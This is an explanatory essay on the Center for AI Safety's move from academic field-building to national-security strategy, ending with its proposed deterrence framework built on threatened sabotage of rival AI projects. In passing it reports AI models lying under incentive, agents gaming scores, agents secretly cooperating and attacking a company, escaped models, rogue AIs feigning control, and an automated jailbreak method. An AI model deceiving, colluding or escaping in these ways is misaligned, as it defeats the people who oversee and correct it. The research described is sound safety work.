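# The Center for AI Safety's turn from academic field-building to national-security strategy

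## What the Center for AI Safety set out to do

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. Hendrycks, who directs it, was then finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and had already built several of the tests that researchers use to compare language models. Tax-deductible donations fund the center, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was a large early supporter. A separate organization, the CAIS Action Fund, does the lobbying.

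In its first years the center put much of its effort into field-building, using courses, fellowships, prizes, free computing and shared tests to create a community of researchers working on machine learning safety. After 2023 Hendrycks focused increasingly on what states should do. In March 2025 he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The three treated advanced AI as a matter of deterrence between rival powers. In November 2026 Hendrycks stopped advising AI companies and called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. How much of this was a change of mind depends on what the center believed at the start.

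### Some terms

Engineers build modern AI systems through machine learning rather than by writing rules for them to follow. They choose a mathematical structure, feed it data, and let an optimization procedure adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research roadmap from the year before the center opened, called the weights inscrutable. Engineers cannot easily trace an error to one part of the system, and they cannot remove all errors by correcting a few lines of code.

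Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and it comes from specialized chips. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general models.

Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. This is difficult because most of what people want is hard to measure, so developers train systems on a measurable stand-in. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of a boat-racing game in which a program earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. Clicks and watch time are similar stand-ins for the wellbeing of a website's users. If a system were far more capable than the people overseeing it, a mismatch between the stand-in and the intended goal could lead to loss of control, in which humans can no longer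 correct or stop the system.

### A research field as a safety measure

The 2021 roadmap contains most of the argument for building a field, beginning with the need to start early. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about three quarters of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that. Other people also need time to find flaws in proposed solutions. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four color theorem, a problem about coloring maps, passed peer review and stood for years before anyone spotted the flaw.

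The roadmap gave reasons to doubt that anyone else would do this work in time. Companies in a race take shortcuts, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. Regulators tend to write strict rules only after a catastrophe. A research community could help with both problems, since ready-made methods would make safety cheaper for companies and let regulators set higher and more specific standards. The roadmap calls policy integral to safe deployment, but the research comes first and the rules draw on its findings.

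The next step was to state the problem in terms that academics would recognize. The roadmap names four areas of work:

- robustness, which is the ability of a system to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks;
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and finding abilities that nobody knew a model had;
- alignment;
- systemic safety, which means using machine learning to protect the surroundings in which AI operates, for instance through better cyberdefense.

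In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, the center's first employee, explained why the vocabulary mattered. They thought much of the older work on AI safety consisted of mathematics about hypothetical future systems, had made little progress, and could not absorb many newcomers. Machine-learning researchers, they said, had a far better record on technical problems, as long as someone first made the problems measurable.

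The center therefore emphasized benchmarks, which are standard tests that produce scores for comparing methods. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Hendrycks and Woodside give practical advice on making a benchmark that other people will use. It should usually have at least a few thousand examples, so that a one percent gain is visible, and it should produce a single number. Current systems should do badly on it, because researchers who see a score of 90 percent assume that little is left to do. Hendrycks and Woodside also concede that researchers can game a benchmark, and that the underlying problem may remain after the benchmark is solved.

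Hendrycks and Woodside attached one condition to all this: researchers should show by measurement that a safety method did not also make systems more capable across the board. Safety and general ability tend to rise together. A system that plans further ahead, for example, may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can also carry out more complicated plans of its own. A large field that advanced AI in the name of safety could therefore do damage.

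The Center for AI Safety chose to spend on people and tests rather than on finding the right technique because it thought techniques in machine learning quickly became obsolete. Deep learning had replaced most earlier methods in computer vision within a few years, and somebody worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have designed an algorithm that was still useful in 2022. More safety researchers in 2009, however, would have meant more professors in 2022, and more students trained by them. The Center also thought that leading researchers cared less about money than about interesting problems, and had little patience with warnings from people who had contributed nothing to the field. It expected well-defined tasks with funding attached to be more likely to win them over.

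The weak point of field-building is its slow pace. The example of the professors takes thirteen years to produce results, and one early reader objected that the field did not have decades in which to build reputations. Hendrycks and Woodside responded to uncertainty about timing by diversifying, reasoning that a deep pool of talent is the safest investment when nobody knows what the first very powerful systems will look like. Another reader doubted the comparison with investment, because investors diversify to reduce variance, whereas someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should send each new researcher wherever that person would lower the risk most. The same reader granted that variety helps the field learn which approaches work. That defense holds up reasonably well if there is time to act on what the field learns, but without that time, this kind of field-building looks like a poor strategy,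 however well the center runs it.

### The programs and their results

Compute was the most expensive obstacle for academics. In February 2023 the center opened a cluster of 256 A100s, Nvidia chips made for AI work, and offered it free to safety researchers. The program was primarily for professors because capacity was limited, according to the center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form. The center's *Compute Cluster* page refers applicants looking for a suitable topic to the 2021 roadmap.

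By November 2023, the cluster had about 200 users, who had worked on 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to the year-end review in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). Of the labs that answered a survey, 70 percent said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. Some caution is warranted because those labs had just received free hardware and the views of the labs that did not answer are unknown.

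The center also ran a seven-month fellowship in which a dozen academic philosophers wrote 21 papers, on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI agents. About 100 students, researchers and engineers took its online course over two rounds. More than 125 teams entered its competition on detecting hidden malicious behavior in models. The center helped organize two social events at major conferences, each of which drew roughly 300 researchers. It also helped start a $20 million grant fund for AI safety at the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. Hendrycks then wrote the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which he later shortened into a free online course.

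These figures count activity, and they come from an organization that was asking for donations on the same page. They do show that academics would work on safety problems when someone gave them the resources. But the numbers of papers and users don't measure whether the work made any AI system less dangerous.

The review also gives government a different role from the 2021 roadmap, in which rules were to follow from the research. Two years later, the center lists advocacy as a third "pillar" next to research and field-building. It says research and regulation both need to happen quickly, because nobody knows how fast AI will progress, and at the same time, because neither is enough alone.

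### The extinction statement

The center's best-known piece of advocacy is a one-sentence statement, released on May 30, 2023, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, initiated it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for the New York Times that the text went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the big AI companies, where some staff signed.

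More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and did not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists a member of the US Congress, professors from several Chinese universities and Bill Gates.

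The letter was deliberately short. Hendrycks told Roose that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) gave a less friendly explanation, that a text without detail made the technology sound powerful and left company heads free to do as they liked.

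Both explanations fit the facts, and they are compatible. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a letter demanding a six-month pause on the largest models. It collected more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading labs. The two letters also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking for nothing specific helped to bring in the companies. In 2026 Hendrycks made a demand close to the one he had left out in 2023.

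The statement succeeded in getting the subject discussed. According to the Center for AI Safety, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded to it directly, a reporter raised it with the White House press secretary, and the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in her annual address. The statement had not proposed a policy, and none of these responses amounted to one.

### Four sources of catastrophe

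A few weeks later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described the dangers in detail, sorting them by cause into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. According to a footnote, they wrote it for a wide audience, whereas most of their work addressed AI researchers.

Malicious use covers people who do harm on purpose, and bioterrorism is the leading example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that some 30,000 people already had the skill and equipment to create a new pathogen, and warns that AI assistants could multiply that number. In a 2022 experiment it describes, researchers took a system for designing medicines and changed its scoring to reward toxicity. Within six hours, the system had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, which someone would still have had to make. The paper recommends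 better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.

In an AI race, competition pushes companies or armies to skip safety work or hand decisions to machines, even though none of them would choose that outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a state may accept some risk of human extinction to avoid its own defeat. They propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

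Organizational risks are accidents that can happen even without competition. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory under no great competitive pressure released anthrax because of poor maintenance and a procedural failure, and at least 66 people died. In a milder case involving AI, researchers at OpenAI flipped a sign in the code that scored a model's answers, and the model learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. To reduce these risks, the paper recommends outside audits, several layers of defense, tight information security, and a culture in which staff can raise concerns.

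*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* places loss of control in the category of rogue AIs. A system might push a flawed objective to an extreme, or its goals might drift as its surroundings change. It might acquire power because power is useful for almost any goal, and it might appear to be under control when it is not. The paper describes these problems as more technical than the rest and mainly proposes more research. The center's original program had the most to offer in this category. The paper's proposals for the other dangers depend largely on courts, regulators, governments and company managers, and a community of machine-learning academics has little influence over an arms race between states.

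## How the center's work shifted toward governments after 2023

In a 2023 TIME profile, Hendrycks said that "the corporate labs are potentially a bit of a distraction." He had recently become safety adviser to one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, and he still considered competitive pressure the largest source of risk, but he expected the most dangerous competition to be military. He predicted that armed forces would see AI systems as a matter of national security as the systems grew more powerful, and that an arms race would follow without strong international coordination. He gave such a race an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity.

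He said this more than a year before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared in 2025, so the paper's central concern was not new to him. The center had been dealing with governments for about as long. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety reported that it had been one of the main technical advisers on the scientific part of that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. It had also advised the US State Department and sent a proposed framework for regulating AI to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked for comments. It also ran a three-day workshop for 20 legal academics, policy researchers and policymakers, some of whom went on to found a consortium of legal scholars interested in AI safety.

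Most of this was expert advice, which a research group can give without taking a side on a bill. Campaigning for legislation is harder for a charity like the center, because US tax law limits how much it may lobby.

### The Action Fund

The CAIS Action Fund, which dates from July 2023, has no such limit. It is a type of nonprofit that may lobby as its main activity, and its donors usually get no tax deduction. According to its first filing, reproduced by Intellispect, the fund was still securing its tax status and looking for money. It raised $718,870 in those first months and spent $139,139, with about three quarters of the spending going to staff and none to outside lobbyists.

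In 2024, the fund raised about $3.6 million and spent about $2.4 million, according to its filing for that year, reproduced by Siviq. It paid outside lobbyists $501,237, lawyers $476,914, and other contractors $765,098. The lobbying figure is a minimum because it excludes any lobbying by the fund's four employees. The increase from 2023 was large partly because the 2023 filing covers only half a year.

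The fund was still much smaller than the center. In 2024 the center took in $10.2 million, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, nearly three times as much as the fund. The fund's total spending that year was less than the center had spent on its computing cluster in 2023, which was $2.8 million according to the tax data in Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

Hendrycks was the fund's unpaid president in both years and worked five hours a week, according to the filings. Varun Krovi ran it full time. Hendrycks's reported hours don't suggest that he had left research to become a lobbyist, though they are the organization's own estimate, and a president can set a direction in less time than it takes to carry it out.

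The two organizations held a joint launch in Washington in July 2024, a year after the fund was founded. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, and French Hill, a Republican representative from Arkansas, gave the main speeches to more than 100 people. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of the year, describes two letters the fund organized in support of federal spending on AI. In the first, more than 80 technology organizations asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In the second, members of both parties supported $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the agency that tested advanced models.

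The center counts the $10 million as a success for the fund, but it is hard to tell how much credit the fund deserves, since many people influence budget decisions. The aim was close to the center's original program, because the institute's job was to measure what AI systems could do and how safe they were.

### SB 1047

The fund's most ambitious project was SB 1047, a California bill it co-sponsored in 2024. In California, a sponsor in this sense is an outside group that helps shape and promote a bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047.

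The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold few if any models had reached at the time. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

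Both houses of the legislature passed the bill. The Center for AI Safety's list of supporters includes more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and over 180 artists. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask for a signature. The center also says 77 percent of California voters supported the bill, but it does not name the poll or give the question, so that number deserves less weight than the others.

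Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message objected to the bill's test based on size and cost, arguing that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. But the size threshold spared small companies and universities, so answering Newsom's first objection would have meant regulating many more developers.

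The center's move toward governments had two stages, an attempt to regulate companies through SB 1047 and then a strategy for rival states. SB 1047 was ordinary safety regulation. In their 2021 roadmap, Hendrycks and his co-authors had expected research to support similar rules. The bill was directed at the company labs that Hendrycks had called a possible distraction, and it did not address competition between the United States and China.

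Hendrycks had held his view of military competition since at least 2023, so the veto and the election are a weaker explanation of why he believed it than of when he pressed the argument and how he framed it, which they may have affected. The strategy paper came five months after the veto, and in December 2024 the center said it looked forward to working with the incoming Trump administration "to help secure the US from AI risks." Both facts are consistent with the second stage being a response to the failure of the first.

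The center also did some technical preparation, applying its usual field-building to a question that mattered mainly to governments. In August 2024 it held a workshop on compute governance, meaning control over AI through the chips it runs on. Fourteen of the 20 participants were professors who specialized in the security of computing hardware, and the center planned a white paper on what they found.

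### The strategy paper and its outlets

"Superintelligence Strategy," published on March 5, 2025, advises states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to compete in chips and military uses of AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responded at once with its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, in which Krovi called the paper "not a theoretical exercise" and said policymakers had to put it into action.

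The statement treats the paper as the center's, and the center lists it among its own research, although two of its three authors, Schmidt and Wang, came from outside the center. The statement is also less detailed than the fund's work in 2024, which concerned a specific bill and a sum of money. Krovi named no legislation to pass and no agency that should act. The statement is therefore weak evidence of lobbying, but it shows that the fund had adopted the national-security argument.

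The center announced the paper to general readers in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The rest of the newsletter's main text covered MASK, a new test the center built with Wang's company, Scale AI, to check whether a language model's statements contradict its apparent beliefs. Researchers first ask the model a neutral factual question and record the answer. They then put it in a situation that rewards a false statement on the same subject, and compare its response with the first answer. None of the 30 models tested stayed honest in more than half of the cases. The center released this benchmark and the paper, which proposes a form of deterrence between great powers, in the same month and with the same outside partner.

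At the end of that issue, the center advertised jobs at a new online platform for journalism and analysis of AI's effects on national security, politics and economics. The description fits AI Frontiers, a magazine of expert commentary that launched that spring. The magazine gave the center a place to publish policy arguments that did not have to be research papers or carry the center's name.

By August 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter regularly linked to AI Frontiers. One issue that month linked to four of its articles, on how to slow AI development, new labeling laws in California and the European Union, the economics of mass-produced robots, and the effect of cheaper legal work on the courts. In the first, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja argued that a slowdown was possible with existing technology and lacked only political will. The article came out about three months before Hendrycks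 called for a pause. Khoja co-wrote several of the center's papers, including one on deterrence from May 2026.

The rest of the issue also focused heavily on government. Its first story covered OpenAI agents that had secretly cooperated during tests and then attacked another company, and the reaction in Congress, where two representatives had introduced a bill requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The second covered a White House framework, which officials had declined to publish, for testing new models before release. The previous issue, *AISN #78*, had covered escaped models, two open letters on the future of AI, and protests against data centers.

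The center's newsletter was covering governments well before 2026. Of the six issues that followed its review of 2023, four had titles about laws or armed forces, according to a list from the Center for AI Safety. They covered the European Union's AI Act, investment in military AI, a new California bill and new military systems. Later coverage may partly reflect the news, since governments were producing far more news about AI by 2026 than in 2023. The audience grew from about 7,500 subscribers across two newsletters at the end of 2023 to more than 24,000 for this newsletter alone a year later.

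### What the center kept doing

If work on governments had displaced the older programs, the first signs should appear in 2024, when the Action Fund's spending rose sharply. The center's two year-end reviews allow a rough comparison.

| Activity | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supported by the cluster, running total | about 200 | about 350 |
| New papers produced with the cluster | 32 | 77 |
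| Online course participants | about 100 | 240 |
| Entrants in the main competition | over 125 teams | 120 registered researchers |
| Attendance at conference socials | about 300 at each of two | over 200 across two |

Most of the figures rose, though they are only roughly comparable because the center's definitions change. Its 2023 tax filing, as summarized by Impala, for example, counts 291 students in the technical course and 36 papers, including some still under review. Papers also appear well after the computing time they rely on, so many of the 77 papers must have started in 2023. Even so, there is no sign that the center was cutting back the program. The cluster and the community work together cost about $4 million in 2023, whereas the center spent $816,760 in total in 2022, its first year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*.

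The center's philosophy fellowship had ended, and a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks had begun. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt co-founded, funded the competition, so Schmidt's money was supporting the center's technical field-building before he and Hendrycks published their strategy. The center also ran a workshop on the safety of AI agents at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and accepted 34 of the 51 papers submitted.

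The center also continued its technical research. In 2023 its researchers helped develop an automated way to bypass the safeguards on leading chatbots. In 2024 they published a defense called circuit breakers, which interrupts a model's output when it turns harmful. The center reported that attackers in a prize competition needed 20,000 attempts to get past it. Four of the six technical projects in that year's review were papers accepted at leading conferences. One of them criticized the field the center had helped create, finding that most benchmarks, including many meant to measure safety, largely track a model's general capabilities.

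The center's pay also reflects a mix of policy work and technical research. In Lucido's 2024 figures for the center itself, the best-paid person after the executive director was a policy lead, who earned about $213,000, and three of the next five were research engineers. In early 2026, the center was still advertising for research engineers and research scientists in its *AI Safety Newsletter #68*.

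The clearest evidence of a limit concerns computing. By April 2025 the cluster was no larger than when it opened, and the Center for AI Safety was not accepting new applications, according to its application form. This doesn't show that the center had lost interest, since a full cluster would have the same effect, and the center's home page still listed the cluster among its featured programs in November 2026. But the chips were a 2020 model, and frontier developers had moved on to far larger quantities of newer ones. A cluster of fixed size gives academics a shrinking share of the computing they would need to study the most advanced systems.

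The Center for AI Safety still calls itself a "research and field-building nonprofit" on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. The page displays eight papers from March 2025 onward, two of them about deterrence. The others include a definition of artificial general intelligence, a measure of how much remote work AI can do, a study of whether AI systems have something like pleasure and pain, and a training method to reduce political manipulation. The center chose which papers to display, and the number of papers doesn't show how much time or money went into each, but the list does show that the center continued technical work after the strategy paper.

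The center's field-building has changed mainly in its audience. Its early course taught machine-learning safety to students and engineers. The course it launched in 2024 follows a textbook for readers outside the field, and a newer course, offered with the education company Coursera, includes ways of governing AI. In December 2025, the center's *CAIS Field Building* described the program's purpose partly as exploring AI's effects on society through several disciplines.

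The center's shift toward governments went furthest with the AI and Society Fellowship, which it set up in 2026. The fellowship brings scholars to San Francisco for three months to research the social effects of advanced AI and the institutions that might manage them. The center says the program builds on its 2023 fellowship, which recruited philosophers, and is of similar size. The new program seeks people in economics, international relations, law and related subjects such as security studies, according to UNC's notice, *AI and Society Fellowship*. The center was again using a fellowship to build a research community, this time around the questions that governments face.

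The center's turn was mostly an expansion, in which it kept its technical research and academic programs and added policy work alongside and partly within them. The available spending figures end in 2024, so the balance of spending may have shifted toward policy work later. The word "turn" fits the Action Fund poorly because its purpose was lobbying from the start, but the cause it lobbied for changed from safety rules for companies to a strategy for states.

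The shift toward governments is clearest in Hendrycks's case, though even there it shows more in his public arguments than in his research. His name is on all eight of the recent papers, and on most it comes last, the usual place for the supervisor in machine learning. The latest, CheatBench, dated September 28, 2026, is a benchmark that measures how often AI agents exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring to get credit for work they have not done. That November, he called for the largest training runs to stop.

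## Deterrence by threat of sabotage: the center's 2025 proposal

As Hendrycks saw it, the leading American plan for advanced AI in 2024 was a new Manhattan Project. The United States would pull ahead of China, be the first to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and use its monopoly to tell other countries what to do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would disable such a project before it could succeed. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which a first strike would bring devastating retaliation.

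Hendrycks explained the timing two weeks later on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said that new "reasoning" models were improving quickly at software and science, and that China had closed much of the gap with the United States, so a plan that assumed a large American lead no longer looked sound. He also expected AI to become an urgent subject in Washington quite suddenly and wanted officials to have a strategy ready when it did.

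### Why sole possession would threaten every rival

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it.

If the state keeps control, it could gain one of two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance" it could subdue opponents in non-nuclear conflict, though their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With a "strategic monopoly" it would completely dominate all other states and could overcome their nuclear deterrents. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after an attack, so a monopoly would require a way to find or stop the weapons that would otherwise survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might expose submarines by making the oceans "transparent", locate mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defense that intercepts the other side's remaining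 missiles.

All of this is speculative. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, Hendrycks himself called undermining nuclear deterrence "a high bar." But the argument does not depend on any single weapon. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, the center's magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They argued that the owner's main advantage would be the speed at which it could develop and field one new weapon after another. Hendrycks told Frazier that anyone who expects superintelligence to leave the balance of power intact is betting that there are few breakthroughs left to find. A middle position is that breakthroughs might come quickly as designs but still take years to build. A network of underwater sensors, for example, would have to be manufactured and installed,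 and rivals could use that time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect even friendly governments to object to a state's reckless AI project, because losing control of it would endanger everyone, including that state's own citizens and allies.

Rivals do not have to agree on which outcome is more likely, because both are bad for them. A government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction still has reason to fear a superintelligence that an enemy controls. One reader of the LessWrong post considered this a major selling point, since states would only have to believe that superintelligence is possible. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful purposes.

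The argument does not apply to every danger from AI. Hendrycks told Frazier that AI with expert knowledge of virology would probably not lead one superpower to sabotage another. Biological weapons appeal mainly to weaker actors, so the superpowers share an interest in keeping that knowledge from spreading.

### Intelligence recursion

In this account, the most plausible route to sole possession is an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation without human researchers. This differs from AI-assisted research, which people still direct.

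Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer then makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. Progress would not speed up a millionfold, because experiments have to wait for computing power and many of the copies would pursue the same ideas. The example assumes only a tenfold speed-up overall, which would still fit a decade of progress into one year.

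The speed-up matters because the leading countries are close together. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage when only months seemed to separate the United States from China. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that one country is *g* years ahead when it starts a recursion with a speed-up of *s*, while its rival continues at the normal pace. After *t* years the lead is:

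*g* + (*s* − 1) × *t*

With a six-month head start and a tenfold speed-up, the lead after one year is nine and a half years of ordinary progress. If each generation of AI also does research faster than the last, the speed-up *s* grows, and the recursion may become what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

The formula assumes that the speed-up lasts. Returns could fall as the easier improvements run out, or the rival could steal the results and catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim certainty. They note that most frontier developers plan for a recursion, and argue that states cannot stake their security on all of these companies being wrong.

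A recursion is also a plausible way for humans to lose control of AI, because they would supervise very little while AIs designed their own successors. Hendrycks told Frazier that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all thought this could happen. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore use recursion as their main example of a red line, a threshold of AI development that a state says would provoke a response.

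For this to work, a recursion has to be fast enough to open a decisive lead but slow enough for rivals to notice it and act. The tenfold example meets both conditions. Another critic, David Abecassis, thought a recursion could take only days or weeks, in which case rivals would have to act before it began. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be faster than projected.

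### Why a bid for monopoly would fail

The next premise is that rivals would not wait to see how such a project turned out. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The examples show that the prospect of a rival's dominance can lead careful people to consider extreme measures. They are weaker evidence that states take those measures, because neither attack happened and both countries built nuclear arsenals.

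American action against Iran's nuclear program is a better example for Hendrycks and Khoja, because in that case a state did act in advance. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States, China and Russia could. Sabotage short of open attack has more precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares several possible futures for AI policy, notes that states have often sabotaged their rivals' military technology.

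Hendrycks and Khoja write that the people who would prepare such sabotage need little persuading, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units plan disruptions even when the stakes are low. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time essay that introduced the paper to general readers, describes a scenario in which Beijing is about to start a recursion. Washington might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters. If the positions were reversed, it should expect the same from Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin, though the essay gives Putin little chance of getting there first.

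The last premise is that large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the datacenters are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Hendrycks told Frazier that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He described American AI companies as essentially an open book to Chinese intelligence.

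These weaknesses are the core of his case against an AI Manhattan Project. In the LessWrong post he added that many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. A government could try to fix these problems, but doing so would take time and money from the effort to stay ahead.

The premises imply that any state making a bid for monopoly should expect its project to be disabled before completion. If governments understand this in advance, they may never start, making sabotage unnecessary. The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the threat alone might be enough. Whether the threat would be enough is the most disputed part of the proposal.

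States could still compete in other ways. Hendrycks told Frazier that he expected the United States and China to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones, much as the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals after both gave up on a nuclear monopoly.

### The escalation ladder

A threat to disable a project could mean many things, and an opponent might mistake a small intrusion for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. It arranges the possible responses from mildest to most severe:

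1. espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got;
2. covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the work without an open confrontation;
3. overt cyberattack, which disrupts the project in a way the rival cannot miss;
4. physical attack on AI facilities;
5. wider hostilities, in which the conflict spreads beyond AI.

The fourth step drew the most attention, but the paper treats it as an extreme measure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by outside researchers who also oppose a race, interprets it as a last resort after sabotage and cyberattacks. Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. He wanted the United States to improve its spying and cyber capabilities so it would have milder options.

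Hendrycks and Khoja also see the ladder as a way for a state to communicate with a rival. Climbing one step at a time shows growing alarm and a willingness to go further. The state can push a determined rival toward safer methods by tying its harshest threats to the most dangerous ones, such as a recursion. If the rival ignores each warning and refuses to negotiate, the state has good evidence of hostile intent before it considers harsher action.

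Open steps work better as warnings than hidden ones. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it warns the target only if the target realizes that somebody interfered. A developer who blames a failed training run on faulty software learns nothing about the other side's red lines. A state that wants its early moves to serve as warnings would have to give up some secrecy or explain itself through diplomats.

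### Keeping the standoff stable

Even if mutual vulnerability arises without planning, it may not last. The paper compares the problem to missile defense in the Cold War. A system that could stop incoming missiles would have let its owner strike first without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit such systems and stay vulnerable to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures with a similar purpose.

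The simplest measure is clear signaling. Each government should know that its rivals are able and willing to disable a dangerous project, and roughly what would cause them to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think this requires exact thresholds. They write that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not defined how destructive, yet nobody has tested the threat by bringing down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless as a red line because people define it in so many ways. States could begin with some ambiguity and clarify their positions through regular talks.

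The proposal also calls for building datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks compared this with "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, the practice of aiming weapons at military bases instead of population centers. An attack on a datacenter that shares a power supply with a city would create a civilian emergency and put the country's government under pressure to retaliate hard. Distance would make it easier to limit a conflict to the AI project that caused it.

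The advice not to harden AI projects against attack is harder to accept. A state that moved its datacenters into bunkers and sealed off its networks would appear to its rivals to be preparing a bid for monopoly, and they might strike while they still could. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

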